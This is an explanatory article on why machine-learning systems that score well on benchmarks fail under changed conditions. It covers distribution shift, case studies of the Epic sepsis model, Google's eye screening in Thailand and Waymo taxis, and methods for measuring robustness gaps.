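# Why AI systems that pass their tests can fail in use

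## What a benchmark score promises and what robustness means

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from examples can score highly on its tests and still fail in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which conditions change as they do in practice, such as when tissue slides come from a new hospital, wildlife photographs from a new camera or product reviews from new customers. On all ten, models with standard training did substantially worse under the changed conditions. The team chose the data sets for this property, so the result shows that such losses occur in many fields, but not how common they are. They also looked at data sets where changed conditions reduced performance only slightly, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places.

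Researchers call a system robust when it maintains its performance under such changes. They disagree about why so many systems don't, and part of the disagreement is about what a test score measures.

### Training, held-out tests and benchmarks

In machine learning, developers build a program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An example usually pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, which is the right answer ("cat"). During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible.

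A good match on the training examples proves very little. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a program could store every training photograph with its label and look up the answer. It would make no mistakes on the stored photographs but would have to guess at any other. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and measure the finished model on them, which is called the held-out test.

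A benchmark is a held-out test that many teams share. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a problem that specifies what the model must predict, a standard data set with a training part and a test part, a scoring rule, and a public ranking of the results. The paper traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had spent years funding research on machine translation and machine vision that came with grand promises, and needed a way to judge progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA began to set concrete problems, hand out data, and score the results on data that the researchers had not seen. MNIST, one of the best-known later benchmarks, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. Current methods identify the digit correctly about 99.87% of the time, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

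### What the score estimates

A user wants to know how often the model will err on examples that it has yet to meet. Stating that quantity exactly requires the notion of a distribution, which is a full account of which pairs of input and label occur and how often. Call the distribution P, the model f, an input x and its label y. The average error of f on P (statisticians also say expected error, or risk) is

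R(f, P) = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over all pairs (x, y), each counted as often as it occurs in P.

Here ℓ is the scoring rule. In the simplest case it gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and accuracy is then 1 minus the error. Nobody can compute R(f, P) directly, because nobody has all the pairs. What developers can compute is the error on n test examples:

test error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

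Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the test error is a sound estimate of the average error. The test examples must have played no part in building the model, they must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. The second condition is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption. In machine learning it normally covers the training examples too, so that training and test data come from the same distribution.

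On a test of n examples, the standard deviation of the test error is at most √(0.25/n), or one percentage point for 2,500 examples. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that a developer needs about 10,000 examples to be 95% confident that the measured error is within one percentage point of the true error, or about 15,000 under a stricter bound that doesn't rely on large-sample approximations. These figures assume that nobody has tuned the model to the test. If a team uses one model's score to design the next, information from the test leaks into the design, and the new model's score can be too favourable.

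Even when all three conditions hold, the result applies only to the distribution P. Developers commonly secure the i.i.d. assumption by shuffling one collection of examples and splitting it at random. This ensures that the training and test data resemble each other, but not that either resembles the data the model will meet in use. Another chapter of the same textbook, Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A model could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, since they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. A random split of those samples would have produced an excellent test score, but the score would have been a correct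 estimate only for a population of sick older men and healthy students, which no clinic sees.

An extreme case shows that the limit is logical and that a larger test set would not remove it. Let Q be a second distribution with the same photographs as P but with the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped. A model with an average error of 2% on P has an average error of 98% on Q. No number of test examples from P could reveal this, and neither could inspecting the photographs in Q without their labels, because the photographs are the same. Real changes are seldom so extreme, but any conclusion about Q from a test on P needs an assumption about how the two are related, and that assumption has to be justified on grounds other than the score.

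For chatbots, it is unclear even what the distribution of inputs in use would be, because what a person types next depends on the system's last answer, the design of the interface and the person's choices. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) conclude in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a benchmark average cannot guarantee performance in the intended use when nobody can justify the assumptions linking test data to future conversations.

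### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a system and the data it receives in use. The usual classification is based on two ways to describe the distribution of inputs x and labels y. The first uses how often each input occurs, P(x), and how probable each label is for a given input, P(y|x), while the second uses how often each label occurs, P(y), and how probable each input is for a given label, P(x|y). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out the resulting definitions, which go back to a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

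In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of correct labels for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. A model faces covariate shift if it learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

In label shift, the proportions of the labels, P(y), change while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x|y), stays the same. Influenza produces the same symptoms in January as in July, but a much larger share of people with a cough have it in January. A model trained on summer patients will diagnose influenza too rarely in winter.

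In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Americans call soft drinks by different names in different regions, so a program that learned to name a glass of cola in one part of the country will use the wrong word in another, though the glass looks the same.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate and label shift, and adds a condition to separate them. Classifying shifts is useful mainly because the remedies differ. If only the inputs or only the label proportions have changed, developers can often compensate by giving more weight to the kinds of training examples that have become more common, provided the training data included them. After a severe concept shift, they usually have to collect new labels and retrain.

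Using a model can also cause the shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts basing decisions on footwear, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without becoming any more creditworthy.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A model reads road signs from photographs. In clear weather it is right 98% of the time, and in snow 60% of the time. The developers collected their test photographs over a year in a mild climate, where 95% of them show clear weather and 5% show snow. The overall accuracy on the test is

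0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

A customer then runs the model through a northern winter, with clear weather in 60% of the photographs and snow in 40%. The overall accuracy is now

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.8%.

The model and its accuracy in each kind of weather are unchanged. The test score was not wrong either. With 10,000 test photographs, its margin of error would be roughly 0.4 points, far less than the 13.3-point loss. A bigger test set from the same mild climate would have estimated the 96.1% more precisely but would not have helped the customer.

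Koh and colleagues use a general form of the same construction. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, regions or cameras. Each domain has its own distribution and weight, and the weights can differ between training and use. In one of their data sets, a model has to recognise from satellite images how people use the land. A model trained on images from both the Americas and Africa reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so a single figure for the two regions together would depend heavily on how many images came from each.

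If only the mix of conditions changes, a developer who has recorded the accuracy for each condition can calculate the new overall accuracy without new photographs. In the invented example, counting each snowy test photograph 8 times (0.40/0.05) and each clear one about 0.63 times (0.60/0.95) gives 82.8%. This calculation fails if accuracy falls within a condition, for example if the customer also fits a cheaper camera and accuracy in clear weather drops from 98% to 90% because the model was not trained on such blurred pictures.

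| Situation | Clear / snow | Accuracy in clear weather | Accuracy in snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95 / 5 | 98% | 60% | 96.1% |
| More snow | 60 / 40 | 98% | 60% | 82.8% |
| Cheaper camera | 95 / 5 | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| More snow and cheaper camera | 60 / 40 | 90% | 60% | 78.0% |

Reweighting the old photographs could not have produced the 90%, because none of them came from the new camera. The developers would need labelled pictures from that camera. Many practical cases are like this. A hospital or camera that contributed nothing to the training data is a new domain, with a weight of zero in the original mixture.

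### Robustness, reliability and attack

A system is robust to the extent that it keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change in ways that neither alter the right answer nor make the task impossible. Snow does not change what a road sign means, and drivers can still read most signs in it. The model's poor performance in the snowy winter therefore showed a lack of robustness, even though it had always been poor in snow. A sign under a thick crust of ice would not be a fair test, since nobody could read it.

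Reliability is different from robustness, though people often use the words interchangeably. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Both definitions come from an international technical specification, and the framework from the American standards institute that includes them is now under revision. Under these definitions, a system may be unreliable even when conditions do not change.

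This matters most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as changing a flight booking. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100, and another has an 80% chance of completing each task every time it tries. Their average scores are equal, but the first agent's owner can learn which 20 tasks not to give it, while the second agent will complete a given task twice in a row only 64% of the time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions on 15 models and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. The paper treats robustness as one part of reliability, along with consistency, the ability to predict one's own failures, and limits on the harm that failures do. A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards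 bodies, also mentions an existing quality model that places robustness under reliability. However the terms are classified, measuring consistency requires repeated runs and measuring robustness requires changed conditions.

Snow and cheap cameras are natural changes, meaning that nobody introduced them to make the model fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. NIST lists such inputs among security concerns, and Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements. It makes sense to treat attacks separately, because an attacker looks for the inputs on which a model does worst, whereas ordinary use supplies a mixture of easy and hard ones. A model may therefore do well on average under natural change and still be easy to attack. The distinction is not always clear, however. Spammers rewrite their messages once a filter begins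 to catch them, and the resulting change in the filter's data looks much like any other drift.

### Four explanations

A change in the mix of cases can lower a model's score, but it doesn't explain why the model is so much worse in snow when a person is not. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI systems make mistakes a person would not because they process their inputs without understanding the situations those inputs describe. Other researchers attribute the failures to training, which rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including accidental patterns that also appear in the test data when the data are split at random. More optimistic researchers think the data are still too narrow and the models too small, and that broader data and larger models will close the gap. Others criticize the tests, arguing that a score on one data set is weak evidence of the general ability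 people infer from it.

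## Deployed systems that failed when conditions changed

AI systems used by hospitals, clinics and taxi companies can fail for several reasons, and a better model would fix only some of them. The model may give wrong outputs, staff may have set the threshold for acting on an output too high or too low, the camera or network may be poor, or the procedures around the system may turn a small error into a large nuisance. Sometimes the test before deployment measured the wrong thing.

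### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection stops organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell when a patient is developing sepsis.

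In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis. It adds up weighted items from the patient's electronic record and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates several times an hour. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program.

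Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. To see what this means, pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not. The AUROC is the probability that the first patient has the higher score, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀),

where s₁ is the score of the patient with sepsis and s₀ the score of the other. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

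Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and obtained an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). With the alert threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so only about 12% of its alerts were right, and staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alarm can help most.

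Epic had built the model on data from three other health care organisations, so it had not been trained on Michigan's patients. However, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributed the gap mainly to the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on hospitals' billing records to identify sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The researchers changed both the hospital and what counted as a correct prediction, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 does not measure lost robustness alone.

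### Predicting what doctors already suspected

An alarm is useful only if it comes before doctors have acted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested the same model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, changing only which of the model's scores they counted. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

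| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so in the last row, a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

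The likely reason is that the model's inputs included doctors' decisions. The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and in 84.8% of the sepsis cases some sign of treatment came before the patient formally met the criteria. A model can then score well by giving higher risk scores to patients whom doctors are already treating. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. An ordinary test doesn't reveal it, since the orders are in the record and are correlated with sepsis.

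The exact size of the effect is less certain. The record contains fewer test results early in a stay, so part of the drop could come from a lack of data, and the orders are only a proxy for what a doctor thought. These doubts do not make the alerts more useful, because a hospital needs them at that early stage. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in other clinical settings, with different workflows, and had published on its positive effect on patient outcomes. Even a weak model could improve outcomes, for instance if an alert speeds up treatment that a doctor was already considering, but a study of accuracy cannot show whether it does.

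### Differences between hospitals

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so sampling chance accounts for almost none of the variation between the results. The index doesn't measure how large the differences between hospitals are, because with samples this large even modest differences produce a high index.

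One of those studies covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other symptoms in patients who are already very ill. If so, the cause is the same as in the invented road-sign example, where a snowy region had more of the photographs that the model handled badly. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, which may well occur together.

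The sepsis alarm was least accurate at the hospitals with the most sepsis, which have the most to gain from a working alarm.

### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the earlier ones. Hospitals can also tune this version on their own past patients' data before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems.

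The old version kept running in the background, which allowed a direct comparison. On the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version was better at every site. This is strong evidence that much of the earlier trouble came from the model itself, and that better design and local tuning could reduce it, although the study cannot show how much each contributed.

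The results are harder to interpret because staff saw the new version's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis required both, so some patients could have met the definition partly because of an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

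The results still varied a good deal between sites:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters without sepsis that raise no alert | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

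MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUROC, yet a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon. The explanation is that sepsis was rarer there. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, a the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, and b the share of patients without sepsis who raise no alert, then

share of alerts that are right = a·p / [a·p + (1 − b)·(1 − p)].

For MetroHealth this gives 0.60 × 0.018 / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.04 × 0.982), or about 22%, close to the measured 20% given that the inputs are rounded. With Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4% and everything else unchanged, the result would be 51%. An alarm's reliability can therefore change greatly just because the condition it detects is more or less common. Holding everything else unchanged is a strong assumption, though, because the model was also worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it in the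 two systems with the most sepsis.

A separate problem is that hospital systems needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) notes that Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation. At 25 the model would have caught no more than 60% of cases in Michigan and at least 60% in the other three systems. Each hospital could correct this without retraining the model by checking its own patients' scores and choosing a threshold accordingly, but many hospitals install such tools without this check.

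The reported accuracy excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. The number of patients the model cannot help depends partly on how fast the hospital's laboratory works.

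False alarms also remained common. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that hospitals check the model locally, silence repeated alerts and have nurses or teams screen flagged patients. Their study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

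### One model with two scores

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. The hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, and clinicians did not see its scores. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated the usual way and 0.62 when calculated another way. Both calculations used the same model, hospitals and patients, so distribution shift cannot explain the gap.

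The usual method takes one score per hospital stay. The team used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This favours the model in three ways. It relies on knowing when sepsis began, which a nurse looking at an alert does not know. It ignores false alarms raised more than eight hours before onset in patients who later developed sepsis. And patients without sepsis usually had much shorter stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left less time for a false alarm.

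For the second calculation, Tuttle and colleagues looked at every hour of each stay from the second hour on. At each hour, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This is much closer to the decision staff face when an alert appears. The number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first, so that staff are not overwhelmed. When the team simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and that the silence then blocks the alert that would have been useful. Wong, Currey and colleagues had found that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts, and recommended silencing. Both findings can be true, but a hospital that counts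 only the alerts it has avoided will miss the drop in performance.

The study is a preprint from a single hospital group, and local tuning would probably have improved its results. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, over a 12-hour window, and got AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85 with tuned models. The two teams calculated AUROC differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap between their results is due to tuning.

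The Tufts data also show that an overall score can hide poor performance in one group, even by the more favourable method. Among patients under 34, the AUROC was 0.87, and 99.2% of those without sepsis triggered no alert. Among patients over 69, the AUROC was 0.75, and that share fell to 67.8%, so nearly a third of those without sepsis would have triggered an alert. A hospital with mostly elderly patients should expect a result different from the overall score.

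### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, caused by diabetes, that can lead to blindness if doctors find it too late. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, Google had developed a model that recognised signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result within ten minutes. The system had the European safety mark that allowed its use in Thailand.

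For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics who used a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The developers had trained the model on high-quality images and designed it to reject any image below a set quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

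At first, a rejected picture automatically meant a referral to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for patients who had no car or could not easily leave work. Nurses spent time retaking pictures and were frustrated when the system rejected a picture in which they could see no sign of disease. The clinics also had to upload every picture for analysis, and the internet connection caused further delay. A nurse said that one clinic screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

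An accuracy figure can leave out the pictures that a model refuses to grade. Suppose a model receives one picture from each of 100 patients, grades 80 and refuses the other 20. If it grades 95% of the 80 correctly, it gives 76 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 95% when only the graded pictures are counted, but only 76 of the 100 patients have received a correct result.

Rejecting a picture showed a lack of robustness if a specialist could have read it, because poor light had not changed the right answer or made the task impossible. If the damage was not visible in the picture, the system was right to reject it, since any answer would have been a guess. The rejected pictures probably included both kinds. Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that whether clinicians can grade an image may depend on their equipment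 and experience. Lowering the quality threshold would have produced more answers, but some would have come from pictures in which blur or shadow hid the relevant part of the eye.

Google's team first changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected pictures alongside the patient's records and referred patients only when necessary. This spared people unnecessary journeys without changing the model. Another option was to train the model on lower-quality pictures.

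The system also had benefits. One nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own worked much faster with it, and nurses could immediately refer patients with a clear positive result. In a later prospective study of community screening in Thailand, the system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reviewed the images. The two were almost equal at recognising healthy eyes. A commentary on such screening still listed slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators as obstacles to wider use. The model could read eyes about as well as a specialist, but how many patients benefited depended on the conditions in which it was used.

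Google had the same problem at a hospital in India, where images from field clinics were often so poor that the tool gave no diagnosis, according to HealthExec, citing the Wall Street Journal.

### Driverless taxis and the crash rate

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic signals dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and held up traffic. People usually judge the safety of such cars by crashes per mile, but cars can have a low crash rate and still fail in both of these ways.

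The overall rate is an average over situations, weighted by how many miles the cars drive in each. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars crash 2 times per million miles in ordinary traffic and 100 times per million miles in one unusual situation, which makes up one mile in every 10,000. The overall rate is then

0.9999 × 2 + 0.0001 × 100 = 2.01 crashes per million miles.

In the invented example, the unusual situation is fifty times as dangerous but raises the average crash rate by only half a percent. Driving more miles reveals this danger only slowly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Kusano and colleagues that compared 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with estimates for human drivers. At the rates in the invented example, that distance would include 714 miles in the unusual situation and, on average, 0.07 crashes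 there, so the study would most likely have recorded no crashes in that situation.

Driving past a stopped school bus usually causes no crash, because most of the time no child is crossing at that moment, so the mistake usually isn't in the crash count. A power cut poses a different problem. A rate per mile treats each car's trouble as a separate event, but a power cut puts many cars into the same unusual situation at once, and a street full of stationary cars is a nuisance even if none of them has hit anything.

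Public records are little help in comparing companies. California has required firms to report disengagements, the times during testing when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. Firms test on different routes and in different ways, so a low number may reflect easy roads. The federal road safety agency collects crash reports, but these omit the number of miles driven, may be incomplete, and sometimes describe the same crash twice. Lin and colleagues argue that such data are useful for spotting problems but were never meant for ranking systems.

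Kusano and colleagues did better on this point because they divided crashes by miles, but this required data from the operator, which has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods and, where feasible, independent replication of such a study, though they do not consider the operator's interest enough to invalidate it. They add that a comparison with human drivers holds only for similar roads, places and conditions, and that demonstrating a difference in rare severe crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles. To find failures like those at school buses, somebody has to count how often the cars meet a stopped bus and record what they do each time.

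| System | Evidence before or apart from the failure | Changed or neglected condition | Result | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | AUROC 0.76–0.83 | New hospital, different definition of sepsis, scores before treatment only | AUROC 0.63 in one study; 0.47 before treatment in another | Model inputs and the definition used in development |
| Second version, four health systems | AUROC 0.83–0.86 | New hospitals, with local tuning | AUROC 0.82–0.92; 13–26% of alerts right | Thresholds and handling of alerts |
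| Second version, Tufts | AUROC 0.86 per hospital stay | Same patients, scored hour by hour | AUROC 0.62; 24 false alerts per correct one | Method of testing |
| Google eye screening, Thailand | Over 90% accuracy | Poor light, hurried photography, slow internet | More than a fifth of images rejected | Equipment, quality threshold and referral routine |
| Waymo taxis | Crashes per mile | Stopped school buses, dark traffic signals | Recall; halted cars | Handling of rare situations |

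## How a robustness gap is measured

A model's robustness gap is its performance under standard test conditions minus its performance under changed conditions. If acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy after the change, then

gap(f) = acc₁(f) − acc₂(f).

The gap is easy to calculate, but it is often hard to tell what changed between the two tests. In Michigan, the hospital and the definition of sepsis both changed, so the fall in AUROC had at least two causes. Robustness researchers have several ways to control what changes, but each can give misleading results.

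### A new test set made by the old recipe

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For almost ten years, researchers compared image-recognition models on the same ImageNet test images, and many adjusted their models until their scores rose. The models might therefore have come to suit those particular photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by making a second test set in the same way as the first. They collected photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to pick those that showed the right category. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images.

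Every model was less accurate on the new images, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Let E be a model's error on the old test set and E′ its error on the new one, and let P and P′ be the distributions behind them. With R(f, P) as the model's average error on P, the difference has three parts:

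E − E′ = [E − R(f, P)] + [R(f, P) − R(f, P′)] + [R(f, P′) − E′].

The first bracketed term is the effect of tuning the model to the old test images, the second is the effect of a change in distribution, and the third is chance variation in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 new photographs, chance accounts for only about one point of the gap, so the rest comes from tuning and distribution shift.

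To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Developers of newer models had had more opportunity to tune them to the old images, so if tuning were the cause, part of the progress should have vanished on the new ones. Instead, the ImageNet accuracies closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

Each percentage point of improvement on the old images came with slightly more than one point of improvement on the new ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A benchmark can therefore overstate accuracy and still rank models almost correctly. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

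The method is very sensitive to how researchers choose the images. For each photograph, the team recorded the share of crowd workers who had selected it as an example of its category. They then built three versions of the new test set, all with correct labels:

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
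| 93% | +2.1 points |

The main result comes from the version with a share of 73%, because that is close to the original images' 71%. But in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that matching the shares introduced an error. Only about ten workers had looked at each picture, so the recorded share was partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. These coins look two-headed, but they land heads only about half the time on the next ten tosses. Similarly, some unclear pictures from Flickr got into the new test set because the few workers who saw them happened to select them. When 40 workers looked at each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this error, Engstrom and colleagues estimated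 that only 3.6 (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

Most of the drop therefore seems to come from pictures that were less clear than the originals. This does not make the models robust, since a robust model should cope with such pictures if people can. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both ImageNet test sets.

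### New places and later years

Researchers can also change the distribution deliberately rather than try to reproduce the old one. For some data sets in the WILDS collection, Koh and colleagues keep whole domains out of the training data. The wildlife photographs, for example, come from 323 cameras, and the test photographs come only from cameras not used in training. The score is usually an average over the new domains. When the training data include every domain but in different proportions from the test data, the researchers usually report the score on the worst domain instead. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses three of the WILDS data sets to study whether a model's stated confidence remains accurate when conditions change.

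Testing a model on data from a new place captures real changes, so nobody has to guess what a new hospital or camera would be like. But the new data may also be harder. Suppose a model is right on 95% of slides from the hospitals it was trained on and 85% of slides from a new one. If a similar model trained on the new hospital's own slides reaches only 88% there, then unfamiliarity explains 3 of the 10 points, and the other 7 come from slides that are difficult for any such model. Without this comparison, all 10 points would look like a lack of robustness.

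The number of places also matters more than the number of examples, because more examples from one place would not show how a model does at another. The WILDS data set on breast cancer has 455,954 image patches, but they come from only five hospitals, and the test for changed conditions uses a single hospital that is absent from the training data. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained a range of models on these data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy at the new hospital still varied widely when the team averaged ten training runs of each model. A developer who trains only one model could therefore report a gap of anywhere from 0 to 45 points.

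### Controlled changes to the same test items

A researcher can avoid differences in difficulty between two sets of photographs by using the same photographs twice, once as they are and once after a known change. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet test images, including blur, snow, fog and camera noise, each at five levels of severity. To prevent the hardest kinds from dominating the result, they divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet. For model f and corruption c, the corruption error is

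CE(f, c) = [E₁(f, c) + … + E₅(f, c)] / [E₁(AlexNet, c) + … + E₅(AlexNet, c)],

where E₁ to E₅ are the error rates at the five levels. The average over all 15 corruptions, in percent, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, so it made about a quarter fewer mistakes on damaged images.

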